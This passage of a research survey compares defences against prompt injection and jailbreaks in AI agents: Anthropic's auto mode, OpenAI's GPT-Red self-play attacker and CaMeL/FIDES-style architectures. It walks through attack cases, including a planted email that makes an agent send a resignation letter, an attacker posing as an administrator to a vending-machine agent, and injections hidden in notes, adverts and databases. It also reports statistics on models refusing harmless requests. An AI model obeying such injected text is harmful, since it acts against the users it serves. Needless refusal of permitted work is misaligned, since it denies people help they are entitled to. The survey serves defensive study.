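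Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 45% of the collected attacks, and Gemini 3 Pro followed 16%. Gemini 3 Pro may be much more resistant, but this comparison probably exaggerates the difference. People in the competition had attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro directly, and many of the collected attacks had already beaten it, while nobody in the competition had attacked Gemini 3 Pro.

Red-teamers developed the attacks in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic acknowledges that these attacks may miss weaknesses specific to other models. Opus 5's 3.70% therefore reflects how well it resists attacks made for an older model. Attacks developed directly against Opus 5 would probably succeed more often.

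A high success rate for borrowed attacks is more informative than a low one. Without safeguards, the browser attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5, compared with 5.9% against its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Yet Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5 achieved the best result to date on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. Apparently, a model that ranks among the most resistant in one setting can still be fairly easy to hijack in another.

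### Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and described it in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports similar or better results on every prompt injection test, but warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

The weakness may concern text that users paste into their own messages. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text among the topics where developers may need to adjust for the new model. If the weakness is there, existing detectors could miss such attacks, because the probes Anthropic describes inspect tool results and pasted text is in the user's message. An operator might have to scan user messages as well, which could flag people who paste in a suspicious email to ask whether it is safe.

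Fable 5.2 is even newer, and its resistance is hard to predict from the results for other Claude models. Opus 4.8 was easier to attack than Opus 4.7 in two of three settings, and Mythos 5 did much worse than Mythos Preview in the browser.

### Has Anthropic nearly solved the problem?

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* has an optimistic headline, and there is a good case for that optimism. With auto mode, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5 in any of the 129 scenarios. The Mythos 5 result is the most impressive, because the same attacks had worked in 71 scenarios without safeguards. The safeguards evidently work even when the model itself isn't highly resistant, at least against these attacks. Browser agent users are probably well protected against the kind of injection that researchers have so far found on ordinary websites.

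But 129 scenarios can't show that the true rate is zero. Even if they were a random sample of the attacks users will face, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% of scenarios, at 95% confidence. The sample isn't random, because the red-teamers made the attacks for an older model. Attackers can study auto mode and design attacks to get past it, as they did with the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

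The security researcher Johann Rehberger may already have done this in another product, Anthropic's coding agent. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes his attack, which he says gets past auto mode 80% of the time. Coding agents and browser agents take different actions, so the attack may not work in a browser. Still, his result makes it hard to assume that the zero holds for auto mode in general.

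The optimistic reading is convincing for known attacks on this product, but much less so for a determined attacker. A public bounty on the browser agent with auto mode on would be a better test, especially if Anthropic published how many ordinary tasks the agent completed. When the Opus 5 card came out in July, Anthropic was still setting up its bounty for the model.

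## OpenAI's GPT-Red: training the model against an automated attacker

OpenAI has put much of its effort into making the model itself resistant to attack. It uses another AI to find attacks on its models, trains the models on those attacks, and repeats the process for each release. The model may be better placed than a detector to recognise an instruction that doesn't belong, because it has the whole task in its input, while a detector usually has little information about what the user wants.

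### Finding and patching attacks on Atlas

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that security researchers then showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link could manipulate the agent. In December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described how the company was searching for such attacks itself.

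OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. This attacker model could send a draft injection to a simulator, which ran the browser agent on it and returned the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker could then revise the draft and try again. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's reasoning to outsiders, so its attacker had better feedback than a criminal would.

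In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent read the planted email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI reported that the attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that the attacker used some strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

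When a new kind of attack appears, OpenAI trains a new version of the agent, concentrating on attacks that still work, and adjusts the monitoring and standing instructions around it. By the time of the December post, all Atlas users already had a model from one such round. OpenAI gave no success rates, so it is unclear how much safer this process had made Atlas.

OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advised users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible, give it specific tasks, and read its confirmation requests carefully.

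### Training attacker and defender together

In July, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a much larger version of this attacker (*GPT‑Red*, 2026). Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) give the technical details in an account also titled *GPT-Red*. They started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as OpenAI had spent on reinforcement learning for its recent GPT-5 models. GPT-Red learned by self-play, meaning that it trained at the same time as a varied group of defender models.

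A round of training works roughly like this:

1. Software chooses a defender and a task, such as searching the web or fixing some code.
2. It chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as the body of an email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to leak a key.
3. GPT-Red tries out drafts on the defender, revises them and submits one.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach. These earn nothing.
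5. The defender carries on with its task with the attack in place.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one if it ignores the attack and completes the original task.
7. Training adjusts both models according to their rewards.

Requiring the defender to complete the task discourages it from being too suspicious. If it stopped work whenever it met an odd sentence, it would be hard to hijack but would receive little reward.

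A model trained on a fixed list of attacks can learn to recognise those examples and remain vulnerable to everything else. In self-play, GPT-Red no longer earns a reward for an attack that the defenders have learned to resist, so it has to find another. In a smaller experiment by Wallace and colleagues, the attacker's success rate dropped when the defender learned to resist its current strategy and recovered when the attacker found a new one. The attacker used crude commands to ignore earlier instructions early in training and more elaborate deceptions later, including text that imitated the defender's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues independently discovered the weakness that this last attack exploits.

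The researchers also compared self-play with two kinds of attacker that didn't learn. One wrote attacks on request, and the other could practise on the defender first. Defenders trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and became the most resistant.

An attacker trained against only one defender tended to settle on a narrow range of attacks, so Wallace and colleagues trained an early version against nine different models. They then tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. Many didn't work, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each target. This fits the evidence from jailbreaks that an attack made for one model may fail on its successor. A developer who trains each new model only on attacks that beat the last one could miss the new model's own weaknesses.

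### The comparison with human red-teamers

OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. OpenAI had internally recreated the scenarios from the public competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* They differed from GPT-Red's training scenarios, so it hadn't just memorised what worked. The target was GPT-5.1, an older model that had not trained on attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors.

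GPT-Red's lead came partly from being able to try attacks on GPT-5.1 before submitting one. Ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without trying it first, and much better when it could try attacks beforehand. GPT-Red did better still, so its special training also helped.

The human figure is probably an average that includes everyone's failures, so it doesn't show that people as a group failed in 87% of scenarios. OpenAI's post gives the figure as a share of scenarios, but Wallace and colleagues describe the comparison in terms of average attack success rates. Whether people are measured individually or as a group can reverse the result. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, most individual attempts failed, yet the participants together did better than the automated attack. Wallace and colleagues also say that people may find kinds of attack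 that GPT-Red doesn't.

GPT-Red also succeeded outside the simulated scenarios. Andon Labs had built an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and took orders and set prices over Slack. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut an expensive item to 50 cents. It also got the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

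In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to get a coding agent to leak data in ten scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Self-play may therefore matter most for the hardest-to-find attacks, which a fixed test is also least likely to contain.

### Results from one release to the next

OpenAI began training its production models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors with GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the post. GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, was the first to train on attacks from GPT-Red itself. On OpenAI's hardest direct injection test, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, had a sixth as many failures as the company's best model from four months earlier. The Hacker News (2026) identifies that earlier model as GPT-5.5.

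OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes two further tests with GPT-Red as the attacker, one with direct injections and one with indirect injections in scenarios like those of the public competition. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of direct attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the average success rate of indirect attacks as 3.77% on Sol, 3.32% on the cheaper Terra and 2.94% on Luna, the cheapest, so the bigger models were no safer in this test. These rates are percentages of attempts, so they can't be compared directly with the 84% of scenarios in which GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1.

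OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) repeats the two GPT-Red tests but drops two older ones because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. The table shows the share of attacks each model resisted. A dash means the cards give no figure.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, connected services | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | Dropped |
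| Known attacks, search and function calls | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | – | 91.0% | Dropped |
| GPT-Red, indirect | – | – | – | – | 96.23% | 99.79% |
| GPT-Red, direct | – | – | – | – | 99.95% | 99.99% |

The older tests show steady progress up to GPT-5.6 Sol, but only the GPT-Red tests compare Sol with GPT-6 Astra. Sol's indirect score matches the 3.77% published in August, which suggests that OpenAI used the same attacker and scenarios both times. If so, the comparison is fair, but Astra's developers had known the attacker for months. A score of 99.99% on the direct test leaves almost no room to measure further improvement, so OpenAI will need a stronger attacker to learn much more from it.

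Different versions of a model can also share a name. In August, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while its coding and workplace products kept the July version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the update, reports only one injection test for the new version. This was the test with connected services, on which GPT-5.5 had already scored 100%. The July results with GPT-Red may not apply to the new version. Similarly, Astra's results don't automatically apply to GPT-6.2 Astra, which has its own card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November.

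### Jailbreaks improved later

GPT-5.6 Sol was much better than GPT-5.5 at resisting injections but about the same at resisting jailbreaks, at least when the attacker could adapt over several messages. This may be because GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks than on injections.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended its training against attacks. The next table shows how often models refused, with the usual safeguards turned off, a fixed set of jailbreaks written by GPT-Red and other attacker models.

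| Subject | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

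The improvement looks larger than it is, because OpenAI had the attackers write these prompts to beat its earlier models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that supplied none of the training data, so Astra learned more than how to resist one attacker. It also did better than its predecessors against adaptive attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training.

GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores are surprising because the automated searches in *AI Security Leaderboard* found no universal jailbreak for it. The attacks were different, but the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's safeguards were blocking much of what the model itself would have answered. The GPT-5.6 card describes some of these safeguards, including classifiers that read the model's internal activity and can interrupt an answer on a sensitive subject. Specialised detection therefore seems to have protected users from jailbreaks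 until the model itself got better at resisting them.

### Marking its own training

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores of 96.23% and 99.95% come from tests against GPT-Red, which had also written attacks for the model's training. Wallace and colleagues tried to reduce this overlap by training GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of attacks and testing it on the stronger half. They also left some datasets, and all of the coding tasks for agents, out of its training. On these harder tests, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every set but at most 89% in any, well below 99.95%, though scoring errors account for some of the failures.

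GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a collection that people wrote for the competition. That is reassuring about known attacks, but the collection is fixed and contains attacks on older models.

The best outside evidence comes from Gray Swan, the security company behind several tests of Claude. It tried 1,810 attacks from its public competitions in early 2026 on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Within 15 attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time against Sol and 8.5% against Astra. OpenAI describes the version of Astra it supplied as "safeguards-enabled", so the model's own training may not account for all of the difference.

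Astra improved in both tests, but much less in Gray Swan's. The success rate of indirect attacks fell by a factor of 18 in OpenAI's test, from 3.77% to 0.21%, and by a factor of about three in Gray Swan's. Gray Swan's figures cover 15 attempts instead of one, but that doesn't explain the gap. If the attempts were independent, the figures would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, a fall by a factor of only 3.5. Astra probably learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack better than attacks in general.

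Self-play hasn't given OpenAI a clear lead over other developers either. On a different Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded ten times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Claude Opus 5.

OpenAI had four private red-teaming organisations try to jailbreak Astra with its safeguards in place, and told them which layer had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. This is good evidence about the whole system, but it doesn't show how much of the resistance came from the model and how much from the detectors.

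Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has also had less training on attacks that use images or several messages. In both injection tests, the final attack is a single message. An agent that reads screenshots, or that an attacker can target over a long conversation, may therefore be less safe than the headline figures suggest.

OpenAI has not released GPT-Red because doing so would give criminals a skilled attacker. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore check the scores, and companies that build on its models can't use GPT-Red to test their own applications. They can build something similar from the published method, but few could afford training on that scale. For most of them, the practical alternatives are outside competitions and their own red-teaming.

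### The cost of suspicion

A coding agent has to follow the setup instructions in a project's files, so it would fail at its job if it mistook them for an attack. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6's training left the model's ordinary abilities intact and that the company checked for unnecessary refusals. Wallace and colleagues also mention such checks but report no results from them.

Greater resistance to attacks can come with more refusals of harmless requests. Without the production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 1.1% of harmless biology questions, compared with 2.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 3.6% for GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI also warns that some of GPT-6 Luna's better jailbreak scores may come from refusing more requests of every kind. An operator who moves to a more resistant model should therefore retest how it handles ordinary work as well as attacks.

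### What is left for a detector

A separate detector can prevent fewer attacks if the model already resists nearly all of them. Suppose an agent reads a million web pages, 1,000 of which contain injections as strong as GPT-Red's. At the rates in OpenAI's indirect test, GPT-5.6 Sol would follow about 38 of them and GPT-6 Astra about two. The small detector that Chen and colleagues trained flagged 1.35% of clean pages, so it would raise about 13,500 false alarms whichever model it protected. That is more than 350 false alarms for each attack it could prevent with GPT-5.6 Sol, and more than 6,000 with Astra.

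Gray Swan's results suggest that the true number of successful attacks could be several times higher, and an attacker who studied Astra could succeed even more often. Even two successes may be too many if the agent can make payments. But a detector whose benefits outweighed its false alarms on one model may not be worth using on the next, even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

Detectors keep an advantage in applications that can't change models quickly. An operator who stays on GPT-5.5, which GPT-Red can still break, gets no benefit from GPT-5.6's training but can add a separate detector.

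## CaMeL: limiting what an agent can do without detecting attacks

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that limits what an agent can do after it reads hostile text, whether or not anything recognises the text as hostile. A detector, or a model trained to ignore injected instructions, has to recognise an attack to stop it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls CaMeL the first credible protection he has seen that doesn't just add more AI.

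### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed dividing an assistant between two models. One model, the planner, reads the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never receives emails, files or web pages. The other, the reader, processes that untrusted material but has no tools. In CaMeL, the planner writes its whole plan in advance as a short program in a restricted version of Python. Ordinary software called an interpreter then runs the program and calls the tools.

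Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. An attacker has altered the notes, replacing Bob's address with their own and adding an instruction to email them every file on the drive.

1. The planner reads the request and writes a program that opens the notes, has the reader extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
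2. The interpreter opens the notes and tags their contents with where they came from and who may read them. The planner never sees the notes.
3. The reader looks for the address. The added instruction may fool it, but it has no email tool, and the interpreter accepts only an email address as its answer. It returns the attacker's address.
4. The interpreter gives this address the same source tag as the notes, because anything derived from untrusted data counts as untrusted.
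5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the policy for that tool, which is a short piece of code. Suppose the policy allows only recipients whom the user has approved or who may already read the document. The attacker is neither, so the interpreter stops and asks the user.

Under Willison's original proposal, the agent would have sent the document to the attacker, because it would have followed the right plan with the wrong address. Debenedetti and colleagues added the tags and policies to fix this.

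None of these steps checks for an attack. If nobody had altered the notes, Bob's real address would have had the same source tag, and the user might have seen the same question. An attacker could also change the document's name in the notes. If Bob is allowed to read the substituted document, the policy lets it through and he gets the wrong file.

### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the main guarantee, control-flow integrity. An agent has it if every action comes from a plan based only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Hostile text can affect which branch of the plan the agent follows, but it can't add a new one. As a second layer of protection, the policies restrict what data each tool may receive.

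Choosing the wrong branch can still be harmful, especially for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents. The planner couldn't see the screen, so it had to prepare for many possible situations, and its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four on AgentDojo. The researchers then hid a fake cookie notice in an advert. The plan already included closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the fake one and went to the attacker's site. A policy against this is hard to write because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen where the agent clicks.

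The guarantee can also fail when agents delegate work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected three agents with CaMeL and asked them to send a coworker a Slack message summarizing job applicants. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent included text from the database in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The researchers fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data separately.

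### Results on AgentDojo

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that, in the original evaluation, agents using CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. In later tests, they completed a smaller share. In *Kairos* (2026), CaMeL cut the success rate of attacks from 28.3% to 0.4%, but it also cut the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 87.0% to 40.4%. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks.

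Both papers present rival designs, and researchers may not tune a competitor's system as carefully as their own. But *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which extends CaMeL, also found that CaMeL completed only 49 of the 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the rest, 22 failed because the plan was wrong, which a better planner could fix. The policies blocked at least 17 more, even though the test contained no attacks.

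The few successful attacks in *Kairos* don't necessarily contradict the guarantee. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) found that AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when they change only the text of an answer. CaMeL doesn't claim to prevent such changes.

CaMeL also needs more computing power. Tallam and Miller say that using two models roughly doubles the number of calls. In Foerster and colleagues' computer-use tests, CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

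A detector can let an agent complete more tasks than CaMeL does, though it may stop fewer attacks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared CaMeL with other defences on newly generated attacks, which succeeded in 17.5% of cases without a defence. The rate fell to 2.5% with CaMeL and to 7.5% with either a small classifier or PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find injections. The agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor, 40% with the classifier and 27.5% with CaMeL. These percentages are consistent with a test of just 40 cases, so the difference between 2.5% and 7.5% may be due to chance.

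These attackers weren't adapting to the defences, which probably inflates the detectors' results most. CaMeL's results need the same caution, because *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the published figures for CaMeL and similar designs come from attacks chosen before the defence existed. An adaptive attacker can't add a step to CaMeL's plan, but could look for a badly written policy or a fault in the interpreter.

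### What survives a model upgrade

The interpreter and the policies stay the same when a developer replaces the model, and they don't depend on the reader resisting an attack. Even if a new reader obeys every injected instruction, it has no tools to carry them out.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this without any policies on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, using five models and 949 attack cases per model. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

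| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | With separate channels between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With CaMeL, the attack success rate was 0.5% or less on all five models, whereas without it the rate depended heavily on the model. Every remaining success came from one agent passing hostile text to another as a trusted request. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks in this test even without CaMeL, but the attacks were static, and GPT-Red has found injections that work on GPT-5.5.

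*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests a different permission system by assuming that an attacker already controls the model. The researchers insert the attacker's tool call themselves and check whether the surrounding code blocks it. The result should depend very little on the model, so an operator would need to repeat the test after a model upgrade only if the tools or policies had also changed.

How much useful work an agent can do under CaMeL still depends on the model, mainly the planner. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks and found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, changing the planner made a much larger difference than changing the reader. With three very different models as the reader, the share of tasks solved within five attempts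 varied only from 65.0% to 68.3%.

An upgrade can therefore reduce the drawbacks of using CaMeL without weakening its guarantee. Upgrades cause more problems for other defences. A text classifier may miss disguised attacks that the new model can decode, and the operator has to refit any probe and measure the new model's resistance to attacks from scratch.

The operator still has to retest the agent on ordinary tasks, because a new planner can misunderstand requests in new ways. Fable 5, for example, often refused harmless tasks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, perhaps because it associated the setting with prompt injection.

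### Policies and approvals

Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and a small mistake can cause a check to miss fields it should cover. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a different system whose check covered email fields with names such as "recipient" and "to", but missed the fields in AgentDojo's email tool, which are named "recipients", "cc" and "bcc". Moving a policy to a new setting can also fail. In *INFUSE* (2026), adapting CaMeL's principle to agents that type commands into a computer barely changed the attack success rate, though this result applies only to that adaptation.

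The usual way to handle an uncertain case is to ask the user. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users may tire of this, and Willison worries that people will end up approving everything. An attack then succeeds because the user approved it, and no guarantee about the code can prevent that. Tallam and Miller suggest letting low-risk actions through after a basic check and keeping the strictest approval for actions like payments and external emails.

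### Tasks and attacks outside CaMeL's reach

CaMeL is least suited to open-ended requests, such as "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app". The planner can't see the list, so it can't plan the steps. Costa and colleagues classified about 43% of AgentDojo's Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks as depending on data in this way, compared with 5% of its office tasks. Some banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which a defence against injection is meant to prevent. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quoted by Willison (2025), proposes designs that deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

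False text can still mislead the user. For example, an attacker could write an email that makes the model reading it return an empty summary, and the user would conclude that nothing important had arrived. Displaying a summary is a permitted action, so the interpreter would not block it.

CaMeL also does not prevent jailbreaks, because it trusts the user. It trusts anything the user pastes into a request too, so if someone pastes in a suspicious email, the planner reads it directly.

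### FIDES and other later designs

Microsoft's FIDES (Costa et al.) gives the planner more flexibility. It plans one step at a time and receives trusted results directly, while the system replaces untrusted ones with variable names. The planner can also send the reader a narrow question, such as whether an email requests a meeting, and use the yes-or-no answer to choose its next step. Every piece of data has one label for whether it is trustworthy and another for who may see it, and software checks both before each tool call.

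The policies provided much of the security in Costa and colleagues' AgentDojo test. In that test, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected GPT-4o agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none against FIDES with them. With the checks on, FIDES completed 41% to 59% of harmless tasks, depending on the kind of work, compared with 70% to 99% for the unprotected agent. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41%. But planning one step at a time takes many tokens. In Foerster and colleagues' computer-use test, FIDES used 29.6 times as many as an unprotected agent.

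Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES in May as an experimental part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. In its example, an agent reads a public bug report containing a hidden instruction to publish a file of passwords. The model may be fooled and open the file, but FIDES then blocks the agent from posting a public comment because it has read private data. However, a tool that the developer forgets to label counts as trusted. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes similar experimental support in GitHub's command-line coding assistant.

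Google has put a looser version of the idea into Chrome. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a second model that checks each action the browser agent proposes. This model receives information about the action but no raw web content, so a page can't attack it directly. Parker says CaMeL partly inspired this design. Unlike CaMeL's interpreter, the checker is a model, so an upgrade could change its decisions.

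Other researchers are trying to recover some of the lost usefulness. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan before the agent acts, so the planner can repair a forbidden step. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) combines five candidate plans into one, which gives the agent more ways to finish a task without showing the planner the screen. *CapLite* (2026) is for small models, but its agents completed only 25.6% of harmless tasks. Removing the code that checks where values came from raised completion by 5.6 percentage points, but some attacks then succeeded on all eight models tested.

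### A smaller job for detectors

Supporters of these designs mostly want detectors as a supplement. Willison argues that catching 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. Microsoft says security can't depend solely on classifiers and better-trained models. Chrome still scans every page for injections, and Parker calls the classifier valuable even though it can't catch everything.

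Detectors can also cover some of what CaMeL leaves out. Tallam and Miller propose screening the user's request before the planner reads it, and checking answers for suspicious links or instructions before the user sees them. These checks would have the usual false positives and false negatives, but CaMeL's limits on tools would still apply to any attack they missed.

Costa and colleagues mention a riskier use, in which the system upgrades a document from untrusted to trusted if it passes a prompt injection classifier. This would let the agent do more and interrupt the user less often. But an attacker who fooled the classifier would also get past the policies, so the guarantee would again depend on detecting the attack.
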